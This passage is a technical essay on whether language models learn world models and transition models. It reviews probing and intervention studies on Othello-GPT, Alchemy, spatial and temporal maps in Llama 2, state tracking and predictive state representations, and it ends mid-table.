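A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces activations for that token, often thousands of numbers. Researchers take texts whose situation they know, train a probe to predict that situation from one layer's activations, and then test the probe on texts they held back.

A probe can score highly even if the network has not learned to represent the fact. The fact may be so common that guessing does nearly as well, so researchers also report the score from guessing. The input may contain the fact in a form that a classifier could recover even after random scrambling, so they fit the same probe to a network of the same design with random weights. The probe may also have learned the task by itself. To test for this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019, in which the researcher gives the probe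 arbitrary labels, such as a random category for each word. If a probe learns these labels well, it can memorise, so its success on the real labels is weaker evidence about the network.

The third worry is the reason for preferring linear probes. A linear probe takes weighted sums and can do little calculation, whereas a small neural network used as a probe might compute the answer itself from activations that contain only the information needed to derive it.

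Even a clean result does not show that the network uses the information. Researchers can test for that by intervening on the network, though the edits are crude. Andreas and his students edited a small language model's activations so that it wrote about Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, as an employee of Apple. The edit did not change the encoding of Google, so by his account the model would still have named Pichai as head of Google. Andreas compared this to cutting a piece out of a map, pasting it elsewhere, and expecting the rest to stay consistent.

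An intervention of this kind changes the state s, whereas testing for a transition model requires changing the action a.

Researchers can also probe for information about actions. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) describes two kinds of probe fitted to language models trained to write plans. One predicts whether an action in the plan is valid, and the other predicts whether each fact about the situation is true after that action. The second kind predicts s′ instead of s. But the action is the one already in the plan, so this kind of probe would pass the alternatives test only if the researchers also tried other actions from the same situation.

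### Beakers and locked doors

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, tested two language models, BART and T5, which had learned from books, news and web pages. They trained both models further on two sets of texts. In Alchemy, each text gives the contents of several beakers and then a series of instructions, written by people, to drain, pour or mix them. In TextWorld, a text adventure game, a player walks around rooms, opens chests and picks things up. The models learned to predict what came next in these texts without being given a separate record of the situation.

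The texts omit many consequences of the actions they describe. If a chest contains only a key and the next line is "You pick up the key", the chest is now empty, although no sentence mentions this. The researchers fitted linear probes to recover such facts and counted an object as correct only if the probe got every fact about it right.

| What the prediction is based on | Alchemy: objects correct | Alchemy: whole situations correct | TextWorld: objects correct | TextWorld: whole situations correct |
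|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, pretrained and then trained on the task | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| BART, pretrained and then trained on the task | 75.0% | 7.6% | 95.2% | 48.7% |
| T5, pretrained only | 74.1% | 4.3% | 94.3% | 38.9% |
| Best network trained on the task only | 62.8% | 1.5% | 81.2% | 14.4% |
| Best network with random weights | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| Assuming that nothing has changed | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |
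| Guessing each object's most frequent state | 32.4% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 1.8% |

The probe's 97 per cent accuracy in TextWorld is much less impressive given that guessing scores 82 per cent, and its 75 per cent in Alchemy is only about 12 points better than assuming that nothing has changed. The gaps are clearer for whole situations, where an error about any one object makes the whole answer wrong. But even the best probe recovered the complete situation only about half the time, in tasks that most people would find very easy.

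The networks' ability to encode the contents of a beaker came largely from pretraining on ordinary human writing, the kind of training that Sutton calls mimicry. T5 without any training on the task scored 74.1 per cent on Alchemy objects, while the networks trained only on the task did no better than the baselines.

For the intervention, the researchers wrote pairs of texts that started with the same beakers but ended with different instructions. The first text emptied one beaker and the second text emptied another. They then copied the activations for the second beaker's description from the second text into the first. This made a combination that no text had produced, in which both beakers should count as empty. T5's next instructions were consistent with two empty beakers 75 per cent of the time, compared with 38 and 29 per cent for the two original texts. For BART, the figure was 58 per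 cent, compared with 20 and 16 per cent.

These pairs also come close to the action test. Each pair has the same starting situation but different actions, and the network's behaviour changes with the action. After a text that drained one beaker, 93 per cent of T5's next instructions were consistent with that beaker being empty, and only 41 per cent were consistent with the other one being empty. However, the output is another instruction, not a description of the outcome, and a network could get this right by avoiding any beaker mentioned after the word "drain".

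Andreas said in his lecture that in Alchemy one can predict a good deal just by remembering whether each beaker had been the object of the word "empty". He said the probes probably detect something like a record of the text's statements about each object and what follows from them. None of the purely grammatical shortcuts his group tried matched the probe's accuracy, though some came near. He doubted that one can draw a sharp line between a very good model of how words depend on each other and a simulator of the situation.

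The result counts against reading A, because the networks encoded facts that the text does not state and used them in choosing their next words. The networks only partly meet the five tests. They receive the action as text and their encoded state reflects it, but the outcome can be read only with a probe. The experiment does not show the networks comparing outcomes to choose an action, and they never encountered a beaker whose contents differed from what they had encoded.

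### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known state encoding is cleaner, and comes from a network trained only on moves from the game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour, so a single move can change discs far away. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-type network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves. Its vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. It started from random weights and was given no description of the board. Kenneth Li, who led the work, is also the first author of the definition above.

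One version of the network was trained on about 140,000 championship games, minus a fifth held back for checking, and the other on 20 million games of randomly chosen legal moves. The version trained on random games had an illegal move as its top choice 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 5.17 per cent for the championship version and 93 per cent for an untrained network. To test for memorisation, the researchers retrained the network without any of the games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on the excluded games was still 0.02 per cent.

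Their linear probes failed to identify the colour of each square reliably, with error rates of at least 20 per cent, compared with about 27 per cent for an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7 per cent on the trained network, but above 25 per cent on an untrained one. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell recalls that she was not impressed, because a powerful enough probe could have computed the board from a compressed copy of the moves.

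Mitchell changed her mind after Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes can recover the Othello board if the labels change from "black, white, empty" to "mine, yours, empty", where "mine" belongs to the player about to move. Accuracy rose from 75 to 99.6 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for always guessing the most likely colour for each square at each point in the game. To see why the labels matter, let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black exactly when m × t = 1. A probe with a hidden layer can multiply m and t, but a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of them. Mitchell and some collaborators tried to disprove the linear result and failed.

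The interventions provide stronger evidence. Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour, then compared the network's top-ranked moves with the legal moves on the altered board. They counted both illegal moves included and legal moves left out as errors. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could reach, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06, so the network cannot have been recalling games with that position. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect just by adding the vector for "mine" or "yours" to the activations, and they could also make the network treat an occupied square as empty.

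The board encoding explains only part of what the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board. Near the end of a game almost any empty square may be legal, so the network may use a shortcut that does not need the whole board. Editing the encoded board still changed the network's moves in these late positions, which suggests that more than one mechanism contributes. Mitchell cites a 2024 analysis that traced the encoding to many local rules about small groups of squares, and thinks it is unproven that the network has anything like a person's abstract picture of the game.

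Othello-GPT has one advantage over any chatbot as evidence against reading A, because it had no people to mimic. Sutton's complaint was that language models mimic people who have a model of the world, but Othello-GPT was trained on 20 million games whose moves were chosen at random from the legal ones. The network came to encode the board because this helped it predict the moves, so predicting the next token does not limit a network to surface mimicry. But this is a result about a training method, and it does not establish what a network trained on human text contains.

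By the five tests, Othello-GPT does less than the term "world model" suggests. It outputs a probability for each move. The moves in its training games were chosen uniformly at random from the legal ones, so with N legal moves the ideal output gives each a probability of 1/N. This is π(a | s), the policy that generated the games. The probe recovers the board state s, and the network uses s to predict which action somebody might take. Neither returns the board that a particular move would produce. Adding a move to the input does change the encoded board to match, so keeping a state up to date overlaps with predicting what an action does. But Othello-GPT doesn't use these updated boards to pick better moves, and the results of moves don't correct it after training. In Sutton's scheme, all this belongs under perception and policy.

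Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test on seven networks closer to real language models: GPT-2, T5, BART, Flan-T5, Mistral, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They trained each one on Othello games both from scratch and from weights already trained on text. When trained on all the random games, every version made an illegal move less than 0.1 per cent of the time. When the models had to predict two moves in a row, they made errors in roughly 3 to 6 per cent of cases.

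Pretraining on human text did not help much, and often hurt. When trained on 20,000 random games, six of the seven networks made more errors if they started from pretrained weights. These experiments support the claim that many network designs can learn Othello from Othello games, but they do not show that a language model learns to represent the board from ordinary writing.

Yuan and Søgaard also avoided probes, which they thought prone to picking up accidental correlations. They instead looked for a linear mapping that aligned one network's activations with another's, and found that the networks represented games in very similar ways. They consider this stronger evidence than the probes. The similarity makes it unlikely that the encoding is an accident of one network, but two networks that had learned the same shortcuts from the same games would also resemble each other. The interventions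 on Othello-GPT remain better evidence that a network has learned to represent the board.

### Maps of places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, studied Meta's Llama 2 models, which learned from ordinary writing. They fed the models the names of about 40,000 places around the world, places in the United States and in New York City, historical figures, and songs, films and books, along with newspaper headlines. They saved the activations at the last token of each name or headline and fitted linear probes to predict latitude and longitude for places and dates for the rest, using the year of death for historical figures. When they plotted the predictions for places the probe had not seen, the result looked like a map of the world.

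They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. For the largest model, with 70 billion weights, R² was 0.91 for world places, 0.86 for American places, 0.84 for years of death and 0.89 for entertainment, but only 0.36 for New York City. Probes with a hidden layer were barely more accurate, and larger models did better than smaller ones.

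Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that the map might come from the probe rather than the network. If the network encodes only which country a place is in, a probe that has learned each country's coordinates can put every place in the middle of its country, and the predictions will look like a map. To test this, they held out whole countries when fitting the probe and checked its predictions for places in those countries. For each place, their error measure is the share of other places whose predicted locations are closer to its true location than its own predicted location is. Chance is 0.5. Holding out countries raised the error for the largest model from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe tended to put a held-out country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. They called this weak evidence that the network has its own coordinates, and acknowledged that a hierarchy of regions could produce the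 same result. They also found single neurons whose activity followed location or date, which they regarded as better evidence that the network had learned these features.

The main challenge to this work concerns the "learned" condition. The words that appear together in text already reflect a rough geography, because people write about Marseille alongside French words and other French cities. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg used these maps as their example of an encoding that might have been in the data from the start. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested the idea with static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it, with no further processing. These embeddings predicted coordinates and years of death on Gurnee and Tegmark's data. The language models did better, but mostly at putting people in the right century and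 places in the right country. They gained much less on the finer order within centuries and countries, which a real map or timeline would need. Fixed vectors for Wikipedia entries, which distinguish people or places with the same name, matched a small language model on places and the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 on years of death.

A later paper, *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026), studied the same Llama 2 model with a probe that can follow curved shapes. It fitted the probe to the release dates of about 29,500 works and the locations of about 17,400 American places, and found a curve for time and a surface for space in the model's activations. This describes the shape of the encoding better, but it doesn't settle the objection, because word associations might produce a curved shape just as they might produce a straight line.

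Under reading A, the result is a problem for both sides. A linear probe can recover roughly where most cities are from a language model, so the claim that the model holds no information about the state of the world is false if taken literally. But a table of word associations holds much of the same information, and few people would say the table contains more than a record of how people talk.

These encodings pass none of the five tests. No action in the text changes the location of Los Angeles, so Gurnee and Tegmark found a map in Andreas's sense, and barely a representation of a current state. They wrote that their maps do not amount to "a dynamic causal world model" and only conjectured that such a model lies behind them.

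### Hidden states that no one has described

Better evidence on large pretrained models would need a situation that no text describes. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) used sequences from hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes with an unseen state that changes by chance and affects which symbol comes next. The belief state is the set of probabilities that an observer of the symbols should give to each possible hidden state.

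Suppose someone secretly picks one of two coins and flips it repeatedly. One lands heads 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. Before any flips, the probability that it is the first coin is 0.5. After one head, it is 0.9. A network could predict the flips well by tracking this probability, though no token in the sequence states it.

The researchers gave such sequences to off-the-shelf language models, fitted linear probes to the activations at 1,000 positions, and tested the probes on 4,000 others. The probes recovered the belief states well, and much better than control probes recovered shuffled or random belief states. The language models had learned from human text, but a random process generated the sequences, so the encoding cannot be a copy of anyone's description of the hidden state.

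A linear probe could find the belief even if the network held only its prediction of the next flip. In the coin example, if b is the probability assigned to the first coin, the chance of heads on the next flip is 0.1 + 0.8b, so each number is a linear function of the other. The paper makes the same point about one of its own processes, Mess3, where no linear probe could distinguish the belief from the prediction. Only processes in which several beliefs lead to the same prediction can show that a network encodes the hidden state itself.

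Whether a network uses such an encoding can depend on the prompt. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) examines representations that a language model builds from its context. The study used probes to find the directions in the activations that carry the information, measured how much of the network's activity lay along them, and repeatedly removed what the probes had found. Judging by its title, a few worked examples in the prompt led the models to use these representations. If so, a model may encode a situation without using that encoding in its answers, and a test of the answers alone could miss it.

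A hidden Markov model generates symbols independently of the network's predictions, so even a perfect belief state would give at most p(s′ | s), the same passive prediction that an orrery gives. Sutton's remark that tokens come at you and you don't influence them describes this experiment exactly. Reading A does not fit the experiment well, because a general-purpose language model inferred something about a process that no person had described to it. The experiment does not challenge Reading B, because the process has no actions for a prediction to depend on.

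## Keeping track of the state as actions are read

An Othello transcript contains only moves, so each token is an action and the board after it is the consequence. A network that encodes the correct board after every move must have computed what each move did, so Othello-GPT seems to have a transition model already. This is the strongest argument for treating a state encoding as a rebuttal of reading B, the claim that language models do not predict the consequences of actions. The argument depends on state tracking, which means keeping the encoded state correct while reading a sequence of actions or events.

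*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) presents Othello-GPT as a compelling example of a language model that updates its internal representation as a situation changes. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes Othello as a process that updates the board, and says the network has learned an internal model of the game's rules.

The mathematics seems to favour them. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, write the general case as

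qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ)

where q is the state, σ is the input and δ is the function that turns one state into the next. They point out that in reinforcement learning the inputs are actions. That makes δ a transition model, without the reward and without chance.

Let h be a list of moves, and let e(h) be the board that a probe decodes from the network after the network has read h. We can find out what move a does in position s by choosing a list h that leads to s, adding a to the end, and computing e(ha). This procedure takes a state and an action and returns the next state, but it gives a real transition model only if e(ha) reflects the effect of a, every list that leads to s gives the same answer, and the answer is right even for moves that no player would make in s.

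### Whether the network works out the flips

A probe could get much of an Othello board right without any information about what moves do to other discs. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how much, using a baseline predictor with no network. For each square, the predictor uses whether anyone has played there, which player it was and how many moves ago, but it never flips a disc. It gets about 80 per cent of all squares right, and about 65 per cent of occupied squares, where the flips matter.

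The linear "mine, yours, empty" probe gets 99 per cent right. That closes 92 per cent of the gap between a baseline that ignores flips and a perfect score, so the network does compute the flips. Garg notes that a baseline with some rough rule for flipping would score higher and narrow the gap. A linear probe for the older labels, black, white and empty, scored 74 per cent, which is worse than the baseline that ignores flips.

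The network also encodes which discs the latest move flipped. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that Nanda and colleagues trained a probe that identifies these discs. This information is closer to the consequence of an action than a list of the discs' current positions is.

*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) varied the rules while keeping the moves. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs. Many openings are legal under both sets of rules but produce different boards. The researchers trained small networks on 40 million games, half from each of two variants, and found a place in the middle layers that carries information about which game is under way. Steering the activations there controlled which rules the network applied to an ambiguous opening, while a matched control had no such effect. It would be hard to explain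 why one small edit changes what the moves do if the network had merely associated lists of moves with boards.

Chawla and colleagues themselves use "world model" for a state encoding, not for a transition model.

### Reaching the state without stepping through it

Othello-GPT cannot follow the equation for δ step by step, holding one board and applying each move to get the next. It is a transformer, the usual design for language models, and it has only eight layers, while a game has up to 60 moves. When a layer processes a move, it can use only what lower layers computed for earlier moves. If the network finishes encoding a board in layer six, layers one to six cannot use that finished board to build the next one.

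A lamp is initially off, and each input in a list either presses its switch or leaves it alone. One way to tell whether the lamp is on at the end is to update a record of its state after every input. Another is to count the presses and check whether the total is odd. For press, wait, press, press, the count is three, so the lamp is on. Counting gives the right answer without using the lamp's state after any earlier input. A single transformer layer can do this because it can add up information from all the earlier tokens at once.

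Liu and colleagues call such a solution a shortcut, meaning that the number of layers grows more slowly than the length of the sequence. They proved that every system with a finite number of states has a shortcut whose depth is proportional to the logarithm of the sequence length. The network combines neighbouring actions into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on, so seven rounds are enough for 100 actions. They also found that transformers learn shortcuts under ordinary training, but these did badly on sequence lengths not covered in training. With limited supervision, they also did worse than recurrent networks, which process one input at a time. Training the transformers to write out intermediate results led them to step-by-step solutions instead.

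Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked for these methods inside GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of language models. They trained the models to give the order of three or five objects after each rearrangement in a sequence of 100. Some models had already been trained on ordinary text, and others started from random weights.

Suppose that cups A, B and C stand in a row. Someone swaps the first two, then the last two, then repeats both swaps. Applying the swaps one at a time turns ABC into BAC, BCA, CBA and finally CAB. The method that Li, Guo and Andreas call the associative algorithm combines each pair of swaps into a single rearrangement, which sends the front cup to the back and moves the other two forward. Doing that twice turns ABC into BCA and then CAB, without computing CBA, the order after three swaps.

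Some models used a variation on this, the parity-associative algorithm. An even number of swaps, such as the four here, can produce only three of the six possible orders: ABC, BCA and CAB. These models worked out in their early layers whether the number of swaps was odd or even, which ruled out half the orders, and then used the pairing method to choose among the rest.

The evidence for these algorithms came partly from probes. If a model simulated the swaps one by one, each extra layer would let a probe read the order after one more swap. Instead, the sequence length that probes could handle grew roughly exponentially with depth. The researchers also changed the first action in a sequence, which made the final answer wrong. They then restored the original activations over longer and longer stretches of the sequence at each layer to see which activations the model still needed. Both methods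 pointed to one algorithm or the other in each trained model, and neither showed signs of step-by-step simulation. The models were accurate up to about the length they had trained on, and their accuracy fell steeply beyond it. Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether language models use these algorithms for situations described in ordinary language.

This is a good objection to the idea that the network represents the board and updates it after each move, but not to the transition model, because Dyna defines that model only by its inputs and outputs.

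A network that computes the right next state in an unusual way still qualifies as a world model. The intermediate results of the associative algorithm are rearrangements, and unlike a stored board, a rearrangement gives the final order for any starting order. This resembles the model of an option, which predicts where a whole stretch of behaviour will lead.

Tracking cups is unusually easy because a swap has the same effect however the cups are arranged, whereas the effect of a move in Othello depends on the rest of the board. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts tracking problems by this kind of difficulty. In the easiest class, recorded values never change, so tracking only requires looking them up. Harder classes allow new values to replace old ones, and then allow the variables to affect each other. Success in the easiest class is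 therefore poor evidence that a network computes the effects of actions.

A group of students carried out the 2024 analysis that traced Othello-GPT's representation of the board to many local rules, and they called the result a "bag of heuristics". One of their rules, described in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, marks B4, C4 and D4 as "yours" if someone has just played on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. This rule is sometimes wrong, and some rules contradict others, but the sum of a great many of them almost always gives the right board. Mitchell compares the result to Ptolemy's epicycles rather than a modern orrery, and doubts that it could adapt to a 10-by-10 board.

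The rule about A4 is nevertheless a small, unreliable piece of a transition model, because it takes an action and a few facts about the situation and returns a change to a few squares. Dyna-Q's table also consists of separate entries with no general law behind them, and it would be useless in a larger maze. So the heuristics limit how far Othello-GPT's predictions can generalise, but they do not show that it makes no predictions.

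### Different histories, same state

The recipe e(ha) also works only if all move sequences that lead to the same position give the same answer. Otherwise, the network's prediction for a position depends on which moves led to it.

According to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about formal languages, two histories lead to the same state if and only if exactly the same continuations are possible after both. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turned this into measurements that need no access to a network's activations.

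"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" uses a game to explain why it isn't enough to check that each next token is legal. Players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A program that picks columns at random, without any information about the grid, will suggest a legal move in more than 99 per cent of states, because columns are rarely full. Only long continuations reveal that the program isn't keeping track of the grid.

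For the main experiment, they turned taxi journeys in Manhattan into sequences that give an origin, a destination and a list of turns. The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained transformers from scratch on shortest routes, routes that were shortest under varying traffic, or random walks through the streets. The networks produced valid routes for 96 to 99 per cent of new pairs of places, and the one trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97 per cent of the time. Probes identified the current intersection from the activations more than 90 per cent of the time.

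The researchers then sampled pairs of histories that ended at the same intersection with the same destination, and checked whether each network allowed the same continuations after both. They also checked whether the networks could tell different states apart. Finally, they forced detours by giving each turn a network chose a fixed chance of being replaced by a random legal one. They ran the same tests on the two versions of Othello-GPT.

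| Network's training data | Same state treated alike | Continuations that separate two states, recognised | Valid with a 1% chance of a detour per turn | Valid with a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi: shortest routes | 10% | 20% | 69% | 8% |
| Taxi: shortest routes with varying traffic | 5% | 24% | 52% | 3% |
| Taxi: random walks | 50% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Othello: championship games | 0% | 27% | 66% | 5% |
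| Othello: random legal games | 98% | 100% | 99% | 97% |

The shortest-route sequences averaged about 40 tokens, so with a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, roughly a third of routes would have included one. Validity fell by 30 points, from 99 to 69 per cent, which suggests that the network failed to produce a valid route after nearly every detour.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by each network's routes. Even the map from the random-walk network had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets. As a control, they added errors at the same rate to routes from the real map. The resulting drawing was much closer to Manhattan, so scattered errors cannot explain the distortion.

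Legal output and a successful probe do not establish that a network has one consistent state, though people often infer it from them. The taxi networks had both and still lacked a consistent state. But the bottom row of the table supports the original argument about Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games treats different move sequences that lead to the same board alike, and it keeps playing legally after other moves are substituted for its own.

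The good rows differ from the bad ones mostly in the variety of actions in the data. Shortest routes and championship games record what competent people do and leave out nearly everything else they could have done. Random play also includes the mistakes. Human writing is a mixture, but most of it is closer to the championship games, so the Othello result may not extend to chatbots.

The study includes one test of general-purpose models, using puzzles about three people and three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, its answers about further clues matched in only 21 per cent of cases. The test is strict, because a single disagreement counts as failure. Its clues also narrow down the possible seatings without moving anyone. The test dates from 2024, and current models are much stronger.

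### Good orbits and bad forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked instead whether a network that learns something new from a few examples generalises as though it had the right underlying state. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

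They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which follows from the masses and the distance. They searched for a formula that matched its predictions of the size of the force, and got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force depended only on the cosine of a cosine of one mass. A simple method that received the true state recovered Newton's law every time.

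This failure matters less for the question of transition models than it may seem to. Planets take no actions, so the network's task was passive prediction. The network has no basis for predicting the result of an intervention, such as a change in a planet's mass, but its training didn't require one.

The Othello part of the study is more directly relevant. The researchers gave networks 100 openings with arbitrary labels, using the same label for openings that led to the same board, and looked at how the networks labelled other openings. A transformer that had learned to predict Othello moves was more likely than an untrained one to treat different boards as the same, especially when the two boards allowed the same legal moves. When the researchers trained networks to output the whole board, the incorrect boards often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true ones.

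Errors like these would make a transition model's predictions wrong. Two boards can allow the same moves now but different moves a turn later, because a disc that doesn't affect the current options may flip. The pretrained transformer did still hold some of this information. When transformers were trained to answer new questions about the board, such as which colour had more discs, the pretrained one reached 96 per cent accuracy, compared with 75 per cent for one without pretraining.

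*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) traces this bias to the training signal. The part of the signal that improves prediction of the next token favours the squares that affect the next move. The network encodes other squares because they help with later predictions, or because the weights that compute them are useful elsewhere in the sequence.

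These results don't settle the behavior of much larger pretrained models. Most of the networks that failed had seen only routes, games or orbits, while a model trained on general text sees many descriptions of the same situations and can write out intermediate steps. Vafa and colleagues gave a small version of the force problem to three general models (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each model received the positions of a planet in each of five solar systems, with ten true force values per system, and had to predict the remaining values without being told that they were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, but this was a test of whether the models would guess the right law from a few unlabelled numbers, and newer models have since replaced all three.

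### Moves that nobody made

Updating the board after a move differs from predicting a move's result before anyone makes it, but an experimenter can use Othello-GPT's updates to make such predictions. The experimenter adds each legal move separately to the same opening and reads the encoded board each time. The network cannot distinguish a trial move from one a player made, since both arrive as tokens. The encoded boards would be predictions for alternative actions from the same state.

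The forced detours are a version of this experiment that checks the network's later moves instead of its encoded board. In the harshest condition, Vafa and colleagues replaced the network's choice with the legal move to which it gave the lowest probability. The Othello-GPT trained on random games still produced legal games 97 per cent of the time when half of all moves were replaced this way. The one trained on championship games produced almost no legal games even when one move in ten was replaced.

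But in that experiment someone else supplies the action, whereas Dyna's agent uses its model to predict the result of an action before taking it. To find out whether a network does anything similar, researchers would have to check whether its activations, before the next move arrives, already encode the board that each possible move would produce. The probe would have to be simple, since a powerful one could itself work out the next board from the encoded current board. Researchers could then edit the encoded outcome of one move and see whether the network's preference for that move changes.

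Every legal move in Othello flips at least one disc. So when Othello-GPT correctly gives a high probability to a square, it in effect predicts that a disc there would flip at least one other, whether or not anyone plays it. This is only a small part of what the next board would look like. Othello-GPT's training gives little incentive to compute the rest in advance, because the training rewards spreading probability evenly over the legal moves, however good or bad their results.

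Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that linear probes on Othello-GPT's activations can separate legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish three kinds of violation: playing on an occupied square, trapping no opposing discs, and playing out of turn. They also built a detector that needs no labels and measures how far the activations shift from one move to the next. It gave an illegal move a higher score than a legal one about 68 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. Both results concern whether a move is legal, not what board would follow from it, and an illegal move has no correct next board to compare with. Cao, Hindupur and Ba leave to future work whether pushing the activations towards a violation would change what the network does.

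Looking ahead is more useful to a network that has to choose good moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the network inside the chess engine Leela Chess Zero represents the best future moves, and that in some positions its choice depends on these representations. Leela is not a language model, and it receives the board directly, so it does not have to track the state. Also, the representations they found are of future moves, rather than predictions of the position that each alternative move would lead to.

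## State defined by what actions would bring

The Myhill–Nerode theorem identifies a state by the continuations that are possible after it. *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2001) similarly defines an agent's state as a set of predictions about what the agent would observe if it acted in certain ways. This definition uses probabilities instead of only "possible" and "impossible", and it separates the agent's actions from its observations. An encoding of the present situation would then already concern the consequences of actions, which blurs the line between a state encoding and a transition model.

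### Tests and the prediction vector

Littman, Sutton and Singh consider a system that takes in one action at a time and gives back one observation. The history h is everything the agent has done and observed so far. A test is a possible future sequence of actions and observations, such as a₁o₁a₂o₂. (The word means an experiment the agent could run, unlike the five tests drawn from Dyna-Q, which are questions that researchers put to a system.) The prediction for a test is the probability of getting its observations if the agent takes its actions:

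P(a₁o₁a₂o₂ | h) = Pr(o₁, then o₂ | h, a₁, then a₂)

The actions stand to the right of the bar, as they do in a transition model. An agent with correct predictions for every test would know everything there is to know about the system, but there are infinitely many tests. So the aim is to find a few, which later writers call core tests, from whose predictions the agent can calculate all the others. The list of predictions for the core tests is the prediction vector, p(h). It counts as a state if, for every test t, there is a function fₜ such that

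P(t | h) = fₜ(p(h))

The function may differ from test to test but not from history to history. When the agent takes action a and observes o, the new prediction for a core test tᵢ is

P(tᵢ | hao) = P(aotᵢ | h) / P(ao | h)

Both quantities on the right are predictions for tests that begin now, so the agent can compute them from the old vector and then discard the history.

### A lamp in a box

Suppose a closed box contains a lamp. An agent can look through a hatch, which does not affect the lamp, or press a switch that toggles it but fails one time in ten. Given the agent's history, it would see light with probability p = 0.8 if it looked.

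If it toggled first and then looked, it could see light in two ways. The lamp might have been on and the switch might have failed (0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08), or the lamp might have been off and the switch might have worked (0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18). The total is 0.26. For any p, it is

0.1p + 0.9(1 − p) = 0.9 − 0.8p

After the agent toggles the switch, p becomes 0.26. A second toggle gives 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.26 = 0.692. If the agent then looks and sees light, p becomes 1. The agent doesn't need to remember how often it pressed the switch, because p contains everything in its history that matters for the future. So p is the state, and the functions that compute predictions for other tests from p are the transition model.

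Littman and his co-authors worked mainly with linear functions, which take a weighted sum of the vector's entries and add no constant. The formula 0.9 − 0.8p has a constant, so the linear version needs a second core test, looking and seeing dark, which has probability 0.2. The prediction is then 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26. The lamp has two conditions and this version uses two core tests. Littman and his co-authors proved that a system with n hidden states never needs more than n core tests.

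In the proof, each test has a list of its chances of success, one for each hidden state. For a lamp that is on or off, "look, see light" has the list (1, 0), "look, see dark" has (0, 1), and "toggle, look, see light" has (0.1, 0.9). The third list is 0.1 times the first plus 0.9 times the second. With n hidden states, at most n tests can have linearly independent lists, and the list for every other test is a weighted sum of those.

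### The same number in two boxes

Suppose a researcher uses a probe to recover p from a network's activations. Although p can be read as a description of the state (the lamp is probably on), it is defined as the probability of seeing light if the agent looks. If the predictions for every test follow from an encoding like this, it has no content except what actions would bring, so it is not merely a static snapshot.

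Some prediction vectors also include the predicted result of an action that changes the system. Littman and colleagues describe a system with five positions in a row. The action "float" moves it left or right at random, and "reset" moves it to the right-hand end. The agent observes a 1 if it resets when the system is already there, and otherwise a 0. Right after a reset, another reset would certainly give a 1. The probability is 0.5 after one or two floats and 0.375 after three or four, and it keeps falling towards 0.2. A record of a fixed number of recent steps cannot give these probabilities exactly, because the agent can float any number of times. The agent can track them exactly with two predictions, the probability of a 1 if it resets now and the probability of a 1 if it floats once and then resets. After a float, the second prediction becomes the new value of the first, so the agent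 can read the consequence of one float directly from its state.

It still needs a function to find the new second number, and the lamp example shows why the vector can't supply that function. Another box could be identical except that its switch never fails.

| Test, starting from p = 0.8 | Switch fails one time in ten | Switch never fails |
|---|---|---|
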